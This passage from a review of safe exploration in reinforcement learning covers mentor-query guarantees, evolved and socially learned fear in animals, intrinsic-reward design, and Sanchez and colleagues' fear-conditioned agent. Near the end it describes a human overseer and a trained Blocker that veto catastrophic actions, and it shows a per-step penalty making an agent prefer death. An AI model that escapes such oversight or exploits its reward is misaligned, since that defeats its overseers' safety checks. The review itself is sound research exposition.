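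The guarantee has drawbacks, however. If the doomsday model has a prior probability of one in a million, keeping the risk below 1% requires a β of at least 99.999999%. The proof also applies to good events, so the mentor may have to be the first to try a useful innovation. The true world must be among the agent's models, and the calculations are feasible only for very simple sets of models. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent's need for the mentor eventually fades, but they give no limit on how long that takes.

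### Asking when a situation is unfamiliar

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) replaces the world-models with a measure of similarity. At each of T steps, the agent faces a situation and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, which the agent never observes. The agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these probabilities across all steps. The agent aims to survive nearly as often as the mentor would, while asking on a shrinking share of steps.

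The central assumption is local generalisation, which means that advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

extra risk from using advice given in situation x′ ≤ L × distance between x and x′

Here x is the current situation and L is a constant that the agent does not need to know.

#### Why similarity alone is not enough

Even with this assumption, Plaut and colleagues prove that in the worst case, an agent that rarely asks is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, although the mentor would never cause one. Their proof divides the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and advice about one section gives no information about the next.

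Suppose L is 1 and the agent faces a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections. A wrong action carries at most a 1 in 20,000 risk of disaster. If the agent asks 1,000 times, it gets no answer for at least 9,000 sections, and it guesses wrong in about half of them. Over a million steps, these risks reduce its chance of survival to about 1 in 77,000.

#### When asking works

The agent can succeed if the mentor follows a rule that is simple enough to learn. The rule must belong to a known class with a finite VC dimension if the situations are partly random. If an adversary can choose the situations, the class must have a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement. To learn the rule, the agent asks the mentor at random moments. It also asks whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about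 to take.

The random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake adds to the risk of catastrophe. For example, if L is 0.1 and the distance limit is 0.01, five mistakes add at most 0.5 percentage points. The algorithm uses a smaller distance limit for longer tasks, so the total added risk approaches zero as tasks get longer, even though the number of mistakes may grow.

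This result guarantees survival but not reward, so an agent could meet the guarantee by copying a mentor who does nothing useful. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to full reinforcement learning with irreversible actions, infinitely many states and no restarts. It proves that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's while the rate at which it asks for help approaches zero.

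The proof relies on the agent never seeing the risks. Its behaviour can't depend on them, so the safety guarantee holds for every possible definition of catastrophe at once. One such definition counts ending up in different states from the mentor as a catastrophe. An agent that avoids this visits much the same states as the mentor and mostly takes the same actions there, so it earns a similar reward.

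#### What the guarantee costs

The bounds become weak when a situation has many features. In the 2025 version, both the extra risk of catastrophe and the share of steps with a question shrink roughly in proportion to

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. With one dimension, this factor is about 3% after a million steps. With ten dimensions, it is still 53%, and reaching 3% would take about 10³³ steps. These are worst-case figures that leave out constants, and a real agent might do much better. But a camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the theorem shows that safe learning is possible in principle without showing that it is practical for a robot.

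The agent must also recognise when a situation is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues give the example of two spots on an X-ray, 3 and 3.1 millimetres wide, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 millimetres, a good measure of distance would have to place the two spots far apart. They argue that detecting unfamiliar situations is easier than constructing such a measure explicitly, but accept that it is still difficult. The mentor must also answer before the agent acts, which a person can't do in the half-second before a collision.

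An experimental alternative is for the agent to ask for help after a mistake. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) trained simulated agents to detect and avoid irreversible states, and to call for help if they entered one. These agents needed fewer interventions than agents trained with existing methods. Asking afterwards works when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, because a person can put it back, but it is too late if no one can undo the accident.

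### Where knowledge of danger can come from

All the positive results depend on knowledge from outside the agent's own experience. Kosoy doesn't consider this a strong requirement, because people already have the knowledge needed for any task they can do themselves, but passing that knowledge on to the agent is difficult.

A designer can encode knowledge of dangers as a map, a shield or a cautious starting policy, but only if someone has foreseen those dangers and can describe them precisely.

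An agent can learn to avoid a danger before encountering it if the disasters happen to earlier generations or to simulated copies. Evolutionary search can produce a reward function that makes an agent avoid something it has never experienced. Simulated training covers only the dangers that the simulator reproduces, and Kosoy points out that a simulator may not capture all the intricacies of the physical world.

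**Other agents.** A mentor can teach an agent caution that no one has managed to state as a rule, and an agent may also learn by watching others get hurt. Cohen and colleagues compare the mentor to a parent. Parents try to keep a child's surroundings safe enough that the child can recover from mistakes (a broken arm but not a broken neck) until the child can judge which unknown risks to avoid.

An agent can learn from near misses without a disaster, and they are more common than accidents. Suppose that every accident begins as a near miss and that one near miss in 100 becomes an accident. By the rule of three, after 300 trials without a near miss, the agent can be 95% confident that the accident rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. If it counted only accidents, it would need 30,000 accident-free trials to reach the same conclusion. But the agent needs to know the ratio in advance, and some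 accidents happen without warning. Plaut and colleagues accept that an agent may sometimes detect near misses, but their algorithm does not use them.

**Similarity to known dangers** lets an agent apply what it knows from the other sources to new situations. A car that has learned to brake early on snow may do the same on ice that looks like snow. But black ice looks like a wet road, so a car that judges similarity by appearance would neither slow down enough nor ask for help.

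## Evolved aversions and the optimal reward problem

Natural selection can give an animal knowledge of a danger it has had no chance to learn about. In *Innate Recognition of Coral Snake Pattern by a Possible Avian Predator* (1975), Susan Smith offered painted wooden rods to hand-reared motmots, tropical birds that sometimes eat snakes. The birds pecked at rods with green and blue rings but kept away from rods with yellow and red rings, a pattern like that of venomous coral snakes. A motmot could hardly learn to avoid coral snakes by trial and error, because the first bite might kill it.

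The aversion evolved through the deaths of birds that lacked it. Engineers can similarly run many generations of simulated agents and keep the reward functions that served the agents best.

### What an inborn aversion costs

Suppose that 10,000 animals live among bushes with lethal berries. Each animal comes across one berry before it breeds, and half of those without an inborn aversion eat it. Learning can't help, because an animal that eats the berry dies and one that leaves it alone finds out nothing. If no animal has the aversion, 5,000 therefore die in each generation, whereas none would die if they all had a perfect aversion.

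Now suppose that one animal is born with this aversion and passes it on to all its young. After each round of deaths, the survivors breed until there are 10,000 animals again. Carriers always survive the berry and the others survive half the time, so the ratio of carriers to non-carriers doubles every generation:

pₜ / (1 − pₜ) = 2ᵗ · p₀ / (1 − p₀)

deaths in generation t = 5,000 · (1 − pₜ)

Here pₜ is the share of carriers after t generations, and p₀ is 1 in 10,000.

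| Generations since the mutation | Share born with the aversion | Deaths from the berry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 5,000 |
| 10 | 9.3% | 4,536 |
| 13 | 45% | 2,748 |
| 16 | 87% | 662 |
| 20 | 99% | 47 |

About 69,000 animals die before the aversion reaches 99%, nearly seven times the population. Without the mutation, the berry would have killed 100,000 over the same 20 generations, so these are not extra deaths. But the population also loses 5,000 animals in every generation before the mutation appears.

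A weaker poison would not greatly reduce the number of deaths needed for the aversion to spread. In *The Cost of Natural Selection* (1957), the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane showed that the total number of deaths depends mainly on how rare the gene is at the start. If the berry killed only 1% of non-carriers, the aversion would take about 1,370 generations to reach 99%, and about 92,000 animals would die in that time.

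With such a weak poison, the aversion would probably never get that far. If family sizes vary at random, a lone carrier with a 1% advantage has about a 2% chance of leaving a lasting line of descendants, compared with about 80% in the original example. Selection is therefore poor at producing innate knowledge of rare dangers, which an agent is also least likely to discover from its own experience.

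### An inherited network that trains a learned one

A species can inherit an avoidance response, or it can inherit a dislike from which each animal learns how to avoid the danger. David Ackley and Michael Littman combined the two in a 1991 simulation called evolutionary reinforcement learning. Their agents lived on a grid with food, predators and hiding places. Mitchell and Forrest (1993), in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*, describe the two neural networks in each agent:

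- The evaluation network scores the agent's current situation. The agent inherits its weights, which never change during its life.
- The action network chooses which way to move. The agent inherits its starting weights, and learning then changes them.

The reinforcement signal is the change in the score from one step to the next:

rₜ = E(xₜ) − E(xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is what the agent senses at step t, and E is the evaluation network's score. The agent becomes more likely to repeat the move in that situation if the score rises, and less likely if it falls.

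In *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt the simulation with published code. In their version, an agent sees four cells in each direction, and its signal for a carnivore rises from 0.5 at four cells away to 1 in an adjacent cell. If an agent has inherited a negative weight for this signal, moving from three cells away to two raises the signal from 0.67 to 0.83 and lowers the score, so the agent learns to keep its distance before a carnivore has bitten it. An agent with a positive weight would learn just as readily to approach carnivores, and would probably have fewer offspring.

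When a danger is lethal, an inherited penalty has to attach to something that comes before it, such as the sight or smell of a poisonous berry. A penalty for eating the berry would be useless because it would arrive as the animal died.

The simulation has no formula for fitness. Agents that collect enough energy reproduce, either by copying their genes with mutations or by mixing them with a neighbour's. *Out of Control*, a popular book on artificial life, reports that Ackley searched for the least informative teacher possible and that his answer was death. In the simulation, death shapes the evaluation network, which then gives each agent feedback at every step.

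#### How long the populations survived

Ackley and Littman measured roughly how long each population lasted before it died out. According to Mitchell and Forrest, populations with both learning and evolution lasted longest, followed closely by those with learning alone. Populations with evolution alone came far behind. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo point out that the original study included no statistical tests and left out many settings. They ran each type of population 4,000 times, stopping any run that reached 2,000 steps:

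| Population | Mean survival (steps) | Median | Still alive at 2,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 12.0% |
| Learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 8.7% |
| Fixed random networks | 905 | 799 | 3.3% |
| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 3.3% |
| Evolution only | 837 | 748 | 2.3% |

Adding evolution to learning extended survival by only 6%, and evolution alone did worse than moving at random. The 2,000-step cap may partly explain this, since selection needs many generations and the cap allows relatively few.

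The way an agent represented its policy mattered more than evolution did. When Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo replaced the neural networks with two soft if-then rules, populations survived for 1,277 steps on average with both learning and evolution, and for 1,149 with learning alone. Populations of neural agents with both survived for 1,075.

None of these figures isolates the value of inherited fear. Populations could die out from starvation as well as predation, and a carnivore's attack took only a tenth of an agent's health, so most agents could survive their first mistake and learn from it. A fairer test of inherited fear would include a predator that kills in one attack.

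#### From dislike to reflex

In Ackley and Littman's longer runs, inherited knowledge moved from the evaluation network to the action network. Early on, the genes that made food attractive stayed nearly constant across the population, while the genes for the starting actions varied. Later, the pattern reversed: agents were born approaching food, so they no longer needed an inherited liking for food to learn to approach it.

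This is a form of the Baldwin effect, in which learning helps a species evolve an inborn version of what its members first had to learn. In a simpler model by Hinton and Nowlan, which Mitchell and Forrest also describe, a network had to find the one correct setting of its 20 connections out of about a million possibilities. The correct setting evolved only when individuals could guess some of the connections during their lives, because a nearly correct network then had an advantage. Learning gives no such advantage when a berry is lethal, so the aversion has to evolve without its help.

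The shift also makes evolved agents harder to inspect. If an agent is born avoiding carnivores, mutations can erase the dislike of carnivores from its evaluation network without immediately changing the agent's behavior. A designer who looked only at that network might conclude that the agent did not fear carnivores.

### The optimal reward problem

Satinder Singh and his colleagues turned the idea of an evolved goal into a general optimisation problem. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, first set it out, and a 2010 paper, Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, developed it further. For a given learner A, the optimal reward function is

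r* = arg max over r in R of E[F(h)], where M ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), M⟩

Here R is the set of reward functions that the learner can use, and M is an environment drawn from a distribution P. The history h records everything that happens during the learner's life in M with reward r. The fitness function F gives that life a single score, such as the number of offspring. The problem is to find the internal reward that gives this particular learner the highest expected fitness across the environments it might be born into.

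The set R must include a reward that equals each gain in fitness as it occurs, such as one point per child. The optimal reward therefore does at least as well as this one, and can do much better if the learner is limited.

#### A bird that rewards itself for looking

In one experiment, a simulated bird searched for worms in three dead-end corridors on a 3-by-3 grid. The bird could see a worm only when they were in the same cell. After it ate a worm, a new one appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors. Fitness was the number of worms the bird ate in 10,000 steps.

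The bird planned with a learned model of the grid, but it treated its current observation as a full description of the world. It had no memory of which corridors it had just checked, so its model predicted food in places where it had found food before. Singh and colleagues searched for the best reward of the form

r = β_F · (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β_c · (1 − 1/c)

where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. The second term is zero for an action that it has just repeated and close to 1 for one that it hasn't tried for a long time.

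| Reward | Weight on eating, β_F | Weight on neglected actions, β_c | Average worms per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random movement) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

A bird rewarded only for eating worms ate about one and then usually got stuck. With the best reward, which weighted neglected actions almost seven times as heavily as eating, the bird ate about 375 times as many. Its model of the food was still wrong, but the extra reward kept it moving through the corridors.

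The extra term compensates for the bird's lack of memory. A bird that remembered which corridors it had checked could plan a sensible search with a reward only for worms. Singh and colleagues argue more generally that a learner with enough time, a stable environment and an adequate view of it could reach the best behaviour with fitness as its reward. Real learners have short lives and incomplete information, so they benefit from rewards for things that usually lead to fitness.

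#### The same argument for fear

This experiment produced curiosity, but the argument also applies to fear. In the cliff exercise described earlier, an agent that picks one action in ten at random keeps falling because its route follows the edge. If it passes ten edge cells and one of its four moves at each leads over the cliff, it has a 2.5% chance of falling at each cell and about a 22% chance of falling on each crossing. An internal penalty for standing beside the cliff would move its route one row away, adding two steps but preventing nearly all the falls. If the agent never moved at random, the same penalty would only make the journey longer.

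The best amount of fear therefore depends on both the danger and the learner's weaknesses. A designer who improves the learner may need to reduce its fear.

Internal rewards can also lead agents to neglect other things they need to do. In a second experiment by Singh and colleagues, agents could find food in boxes, but only in the second half of their lives. The best of 54,000 reward functions penalised opening a box slightly less than other hungry moments, so the agents had practised by the time food appeared. Some other functions made agents open boxes even more often, but these agents did not stop to eat. Griffioen, Smit and Eiben (2008) had a similar problem with evolving agents rewarded for energy, which neglected mating until mating itself brought a reward.

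Singh and colleagues distinguish their approach from reward shaping that is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. Such shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different starting Q-values, which it gradually unlearns. That isn't enough for the worm-hunting bird, which needs the extra reward throughout its life. It might be enough for a lethal danger. If an agent starts with a low Q-value for eating the berry and never tries it, it never gathers the experience that would change the value. But an agent that sometimes acts at random would still risk eating it.

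### Learning the reward by gradient

Singh and colleagues tested reward functions more or less one by one, which is impractical for a neural network with thousands of weights. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) introduced a gradient method in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018) developed a version for deep learning in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, which alternates between two updates:

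θ′ = θ + α ∇_θ J_total(θ, η)

η′ = η + β ∇_η J_task(θ′)

Here θ denotes the policy's weights, η the weights of a second network that produces the internal reward, and α and β the step sizes. The first update increases J_total, the policy's return from the internal reward and the task's own reward combined. The second changes η in the direction that would have increased the updated policy's return from the task reward alone, J_task. The chain rule gives this direction because the updated policy weights, θ′, depend on η.

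This method adjusts the reward during a single agent's training, so it can't help that agent avoid its first disaster. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2020), Zheng, Oh and colleagues trained one internal reward across many lifetimes. In one task, the values of three objects changed between lifetimes, but one was never worth collecting. The learned reward led new agents to avoid that object and try the other two. It thus acted as an inherited aversion, and it also worked for agents with a different learning algorithm.

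Gradients make the search more efficient, but the reward network still can't learn an aversion to a disaster too rare to occur in any of the training lives.

Later work varies what the agent inherits. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (2024) returned to evolution, using reinforcement learners that cannot replay past choices and whose surroundings change around them. In *Discovering State-of-the-Art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2025), Oh, Farquhar and colleagues used gradients to learn the whole rule by which an agent updates its policy and predictions. Midler and Vazquez (2026) treat evolution as setting the starting point from which a neural network learns. An inherited starting point can protect an animal at its first encounter, but later learning can overwrite it. An inherited reward lasts, but it protects only if it responds to a cue that comes before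 the harm. (The ready-made withdrawal actions in Mahajan and colleagues' simulations were a starting point that learning could not change.)

### Inborn and prepared fears in animals

Biologists distinguish innate fears, which an animal shows at its first encounter with the stimulus, from prepared fears, which it must learn but learns unusually easily. The motmots' avoidance of ringed patterns is innate, as is the response of mice to an expanding disc overhead.

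The classic evidence for prepared learning comes from *Relation of Cue to Consequence in Avoidance Learning* (1966) by John Garcia and Robert Koelling. Thirsty rats drank flavoured water while lights flashed and a device clicked. Rats that became ill afterwards avoided the flavour but not the lights and clicks, while rats that received electric shocks avoided the lights and clicks but not the flavour. Both groups had met the same cues, so the rats must have been predisposed to link illness with taste and pain with sights and sounds. An ordinary Q-learner has no such predisposition and would need more experience to learn which cue predicted harm.

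Martin Seligman applied this idea to people in *Phobias and Preparedness* (1971), which proposed that evolution has made some fears, such as those of snakes and heights, easy to acquire. Experiments with monkeys provide some of the best support. Laboratory-raised monkeys usually show little fear of snakes. Michael Cook and Susan Mineka (1989) showed such monkeys edited videos in which another monkey appeared terrified of a toy snake, a toy crocodile, a toy rabbit or flowers. The viewers learned to fear the snake and the crocodile, but not the rabbit or the flowers. Evolution seems to have biased the monkeys to learn certain fears from little evidence.

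It is much less clear how specific such biases are, especially in people. In some experiments, people learned to sweat in response to pictures that were followed by shocks, and this response faded more slowly for snakes or spiders than for flowers. Attempts to repeat this have had mixed results. In *Preparedness and Phobias* (1995), Graham Davey argued that people already expect bad things to follow snakes. That expectation could come from culture as well as evolution. Vanessa LoBue and Karen Adolph reviewed studies of babies in *Fear in Infancy* (2019) and argued against inborn fears of snakes, spiders and heights. Babies may look at snakes quickly or avoid a steep drop without being afraid.

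Even a famous example of a specific innate fear is now doubtful. In the 1930s, Konrad Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen moved a cardboard silhouette above young birds. It looked like a hawk when moved in one direction and like a goose in the other, and the birds seemed more alarmed by the hawk. Wolfgang Schleidt later found that young turkeys stopped reacting to whichever shape they saw often. Geese pass overhead more often than hawks, so the birds could learn the difference by getting used to geese.

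A broad inborn alarm that experience can narrow benefits the species. A response to anything large and fast overhead protects against many predators, including rare ones, so selection favours it more strongly than a separate response to each. More specific aversions can also evolve, such as the motmots' aversion to a conspicuous pattern on an often deadly animal.

### When the environment changes

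The optimal reward is best on average over the environments in the distribution P, but it is not guaranteed to work well in a real environment outside P.

A new danger can kill animals that have no aversion to it. People introduced cane toads to Australia in 1935, and the northern quoll, a small marsupial predator, had no inborn reason to avoid them. A large toad has enough poison to kill a quoll that bites it. Quoll populations collapsed as the toads spread, although a few populations survived. *Targeted Gene Flow and Rapid Adaptation in an Endangered Marsupial* (Kelly and Phillips, 2018) reports that captive-born young from surviving populations tended to avoid toads, even though they had never met one. The species had begun to acquire the aversion, but only after most of the quolls in many areas had died.

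An aversion can also outlast its danger. Suppose that the berries in the earlier example become harmless and nutritious, and that animals that refuse them have 1% fewer young. The share of animals with the aversion would take more than 900 generations to fall from 99% to 1%. An individual that never tastes a berry can't correct the mistake unless some other process overrides the fear.

Animals may lose much of their caution where predators are absent. In *Island Tameness*, Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014) compared 66 lizard species and found that those on islands let a person come closer before fleeing, especially on islands far from the mainland. Such tameness saves energy but becomes dangerous when people introduce predators such as cats.

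Software agents, unlike animals, can pass on what they learned during their lives. According to *Out of Control*, Ackley and Littman tried this on some difficult problems and got solutions almost twice as good as with ordinary inheritance. But *Design, Evaluation and Comparison of Evolution and Reinforcement Learning Models* (Mclean, 2001) found that passing on learned behaviour worked well in stable worlds, while inherited genes combined with fresh learning did better in unstable ones. Learned habits fit the parents' environment closely, so they become outdated sooner.

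Designers can also misjudge what suits a population. Ackley edited the genes of some successful evolved agents to exploit resources they had overlooked. The edited agents did better as individuals, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted they would last more than 300 generations.

### Copying the brain's steering circuits

Some researchers want to copy the brain's evolved solution. An essay in the magazine Asterisk describes a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety. Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The steering subsystem supplies reflexes and the reward signals that train the learning subsystem. It also processes sensory input separately from the cortex. The superior colliculus, part of the midbrain, detects movement, faces and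 threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene.

Hardwired circuits cannot recognise learned concepts such as "unsafe ladder", so Byrnes proposes that other circuits, which he calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict what the steering subsystem is about to do. One assessor might predict flight. At first, only a looming shape would trigger the flight response, but the assessor could learn which sights and thoughts usually precede it. This resembles Lipton and colleagues' fear model, except that the training labels come from an inborn alarm rather than a catastrophe. If the alarm goes off before any harm occurs, the learner can acquire new fears without a catastrophe.

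Byrnes hopes a similar arrangement could give a future brain-like AI concern for others. The Asterisk essay supports the research but says that the theory is far from validated and that its circuits are not fully worked out. Testing them might take large brain-mapping projects and many years. As evidence for the theory, the essay cites a 2023 study that found a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That fits the theory, but these regions also control hormones, temperature and breathing, which could also require many cell types.

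A more basic objection is that AI may not need such circuits. In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", the reinforcement learning researcher Rich Sutton argued that general methods with more computing power tend to beat designs based on human knowledge. Byrnes expects that large language models will not lead to general intelligence and that developers will turn to more brain-like designs. He accepts that if he is wrong, his model has little to offer AI safety. Even if he is right, the brain's steering circuits evolved for animal bodies and ancestral dangers, so engineers could copy their structure but would still have to decide what the AI should treat as dangerous.

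## Learning fear from other people and other agents

Aversions evolve too late to protect the first animals that meet a new danger, as happened when quolls encountered cane toads. Many animals reduce this harm by learning from one another. A monkey can come to fear snakes by seeing another monkey panic, and a person can come to fear a picture after being warned that a shock will follow it. Engineers have similarly trained agents on recordings of dangerous behaviour, on a human overseer's decisions, and on the pulse of people driving a simulated car.

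### Monkeys, snakes and flowers

In a 1984 experiment by Susan Mineka and colleagues, six monkeys that were not afraid of snakes watched their parents react to real, toy and model snakes. Five of the six quickly became afraid. *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance* reports that their fear carried over to similar objects and new places.

In *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, Cook and Mineka (1989) used edited videos to control exactly what observer monkeys saw. The observers learned to fear toy snakes but not flowers. The researchers began with 22 monkeys, which watched two tapes in each of 12 sessions. Each tape had six one-minute scenes in which the filmed monkey appeared terrified and 14 short scenes in which it calmly reached over a wooden block for food. Afterwards, the observers had to reach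 over the snakes or flowers to get food, so hesitation indicated fear.

The 12 sessions contained 144 minutes of frightened behaviour. In a second test, the monkeys' responses did not change significantly after the fourth session, so 48 minutes may have been enough.

The observers learned to fear snakes from the model monkeys' reactions alone, since no snake harmed any monkey on the tapes. One of the two model monkeys had learned its own fear of snakes by watching another monkey. Earlier work in the same laboratory found that the more frightened the model monkey was, the more frightened the observer became. A frightened companion can therefore give a graded warning before any harm occurs, whereas Lipton and colleagues' fear model gets only a yes-or-no label after a crash.

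### Observation and instruction in people

*Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans* describes the usual laboratory method. Participants watch a film in which a demonstrator receives something unpleasant, such as a shock, after one picture but never after another. They then see the same pictures but receive no shocks themselves.

*Social modulation of decision-making* describes a study in which Olsson and Phelps compared learning fear by watching others with learning it from direct experience and from verbal warnings. People who had received shocks, or had watched someone else receive them, responded to a picture associated with the shocks even when a second image followed so quickly that they didn't consciously see the first. People who had only heard a warning responded only when they consciously saw the picture. A verbal warning may therefore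 work only if the person recognises what it describes.

Most such studies measure bodily arousal, which does not show whether fear learned from others changes what people do. In *Social threat learning transfers to decision making in humans*, Lindström, Golkar and colleagues (2019) tested this in three experiments with 120 people and found that threats learned from others affected later decisions. Observation and instruction seem to influence decisions through different learning mechanisms, according to the announcement of the results by Karolinska Institutet (2019), a Swedish medical university. That conclusion comes from computational models of people's choices, because the study did not measure brain activity.

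Selbing, Sandberg and colleagues found in *The Transfer of Social Threat Learning to Decision Making* that the effect can also survive extinction, in which people repeatedly encounter the cue without harm.

Kang (2025) looked for the effect in the brain, using a model with a weight that sets how much Pavlovian values contribute to a person's choices, much like ω in Pavlovian avoidance learning. Activity in the periaqueductal gray tracked people's prediction errors while they learned about a threat from someone else, and correlated with the weight when they later made their own choices. This suggests that the region, which is known for organising freezing and flight, helps people learn caution from another person's pain, although these correlations cannot establish that it does.

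Experiments on mice provide stronger evidence about causes, because researchers can switch off a single connection between brain regions. A mouse that watches another mouse receive shocks often freezes, and it learns from those shocks without being harmed itself. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* (2025) summarises earlier findings about the brain circuit involved. Some neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, become active when the other mouse receives a shock, and this region sends signals to the basolateral amygdala. When researchers used light to silence that connection during the shocks, the observers showed less fear.

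### Recorded walks towards a fatal edge

Rodney Sanchez and colleagues applied social learning to a reinforcement learner in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*. Their agent walks towards a goal in Sidewalk, a simulated street scene, and sees only what is in front of it. Entering the road kills the agent and ends the episode without a penalty. An agent that reaches the goal earns up to 1 point, and less if it takes longer. An agent that dies or doesn't reach the goal within 150 steps earns nothing, so a plain learner gets no direct sign that the road is deadly.

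To provide one, Sanchez and colleagues recorded 38 short sequences in which the agent approached the road within three actions, and 38 in which it moved in any other direction. The recordings play the role of a parent's warnings. A neural network with an external memory learns to tell the two kinds apart, and then monitors the agent at every step:

- It converts the last three camera images into a list of numbers, e.
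- It compares e with each stored memory, mᵢ, using their cosine similarity, (e · mᵢ) / (|e| |mᵢ|), which is 1 when the two lists are proportional.
- From the similarities and e, it estimates the probability that the agent is repeating the dangerous behaviour.
- If this probability exceeds a threshold, the agent loses reward in proportion to it.

This is close to intrinsic fear with a fear radius of three steps and a danger buffer that someone else filled before training. A sequence also shows whether the agent is walking towards danger or backing away, while a single image of the road shows only that danger is near.

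The theory includes a reliability factor, κ, that reduces the influence of an untrustworthy teacher. Sanchez and colleagues set it to 1 throughout, reasoning that young animals trust their parents. The experiments therefore don't show the effect of wrong warnings.

They trained each version with PPO, a standard algorithm that learns from its latest experience. The table gives averages over five runs of 1,000 episodes:

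| Version | Episode length (steps) | Fear penalty per episode | Task reward | Highest task reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 115.1 ± 7.7 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Single-image fear | 60.8 ± 18.5 | −29.6 ± 9.1 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.028 |
| Sequence fear, low threshold (0.25) | 128.7 ± 9.1 | −6.2 ± 1.3 | 0.001 ± 0.002 | 0.057 |
| Sequence fear, middle threshold (0.60) | 135.4 ± 10.9 | −3.6 ± 3.8 | 0.000 ± 0.001 | 0.026 |
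| Sequence fear, high threshold (0.95) | 108.0 ± 6.5 | −9.5 ± 4.5 | 0.001 ± 0.003 | 0.082 |
| Offline method | – | – | 0.769 ± 0.060 | 0.820 |

The agent lived longer than the plain learner at the low and middle thresholds. If the ± values are standard deviations across the five runs, the gain of 20 steps at the middle threshold is unlikely to be due to chance, but the loss of 7 steps at the high threshold could be.

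None of the fearful agents learned the task. Their task reward of about 0.001 means that they almost never reached the goal. In one example run at the low threshold, the agent simply moved to a place where the fear penalty was zero. The plain learner never reached the goal either, which Sanchez and colleagues attribute to PPO's weak exploration. The offline method earned 0.77, but Sanchez and colleagues treat that score as an upper limit because the method had an optimal policy to guide it.

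A person could record the examples without hurting anyone, for instance by steering a physical robot towards a drop and stopping just short of it. But although the recordings reduced the number of deaths, the agent still died during its own training. Since it almost never reached the goal, nearly every episode shorter than 150 steps must have ended with a death in the road. An average of 135 steps implies that at least one episode in ten ended that way, or about 100 deaths per run.

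### When a constant penalty makes death attractive

Single-image fear nearly halved the agent's life. The penalty averaged almost half a point per step (29.6 points over 60.8 steps), because the network always found some resemblance between the current image and its memories of danger. Sanchez and colleagues compare this to a "living cost", which can make a crash attractive just as an inflated fear score can in intrinsic fear. If every step costs c, the penalties over n more steps add up to

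c (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ)

With c at 0.49 and a discount factor γ of 0.99, an agent that walks to a goal 20 steps away receives about 9 points of penalties and a reward of less than 1. If it walks into a road three steps away, it receives about 1.5 points of penalties, and then the penalties stop. An agent that maximises its reward should therefore choose the road.

The size of the penalty does not have to be wrong for this to happen. What matters is that the agent can escape the penalty by dying but not by behaving well. A designer can fix this in at least two ways:

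- Charge for death itself. The charge has to exceed c / (1 − γ), the cost of living forever, which is 49 points here.
- Make safe behaviour free. If the penalty is zero away from the road, the agent can stop it by walking away.

A penalty for dying teaches the agent only after it has died at least once. The threshold in the sequence-based version is meant to leave safe behaviour unpenalised, which doesn't require a death. The average penalty in that version was only 0.03 points per step at the middle threshold, 0.05 at the low one and 0.09 at the high one. Among the four fearful versions, the agents with the lowest penalty per step lived longest. This fits the explanation that penalties on each step shorten the agent's life, but the pattern could also arise because an agent that stays near the road collects more penalties and dies sooner.

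The paper's text does not always match its table. In one passage, episodes are longest with the low threshold, while another correctly says they are longest with the middle one. The text also makes the general claim that the method extended the agent's life, although agents with the high threshold had shorter lives than the plain learner. The text and appendix also give different values for the interval between policy updates (450 steps in the text, 350 in the appendix) and for the training of the sequence network (300 rounds in the text, 150 in the appendix).

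A discrepancy in the pseudocode could matter more. The pseudocode multiplies the danger probability by β and never checks a threshold, although β is defined elsewhere as the threshold. If the experiments followed the pseudocode, the "high-threshold" agents actually had a penalty weight almost four times that of the "low-threshold" ones. This would help explain why the "high-threshold" agents received the largest penalties of the three sequence-based versions and lived the shortest lives.

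### A human overseer and a trained substitute

A teacher can also stop the agent before it does harm. In Pong experiments by Saunders and colleagues, a filter learned to do this from a person. For the first four and a half hours of training, a researcher watched every frame of a slowed-down game. Whenever the agent proposed a catastrophic action, the researcher substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. The system recorded which actions the researcher blocked and which the researcher allowed.

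A second network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions and took over, so the game could run at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. Saunders and colleagues set the Blocker to intervene even when a catastrophe was far from certain, because missing one is worse than a false alarm.

They tested the scheme on three Atari games. Without oversight, an agent caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each. With it, the results depended on how varied the catastrophes were:

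- In Pong, there were no catastrophes.
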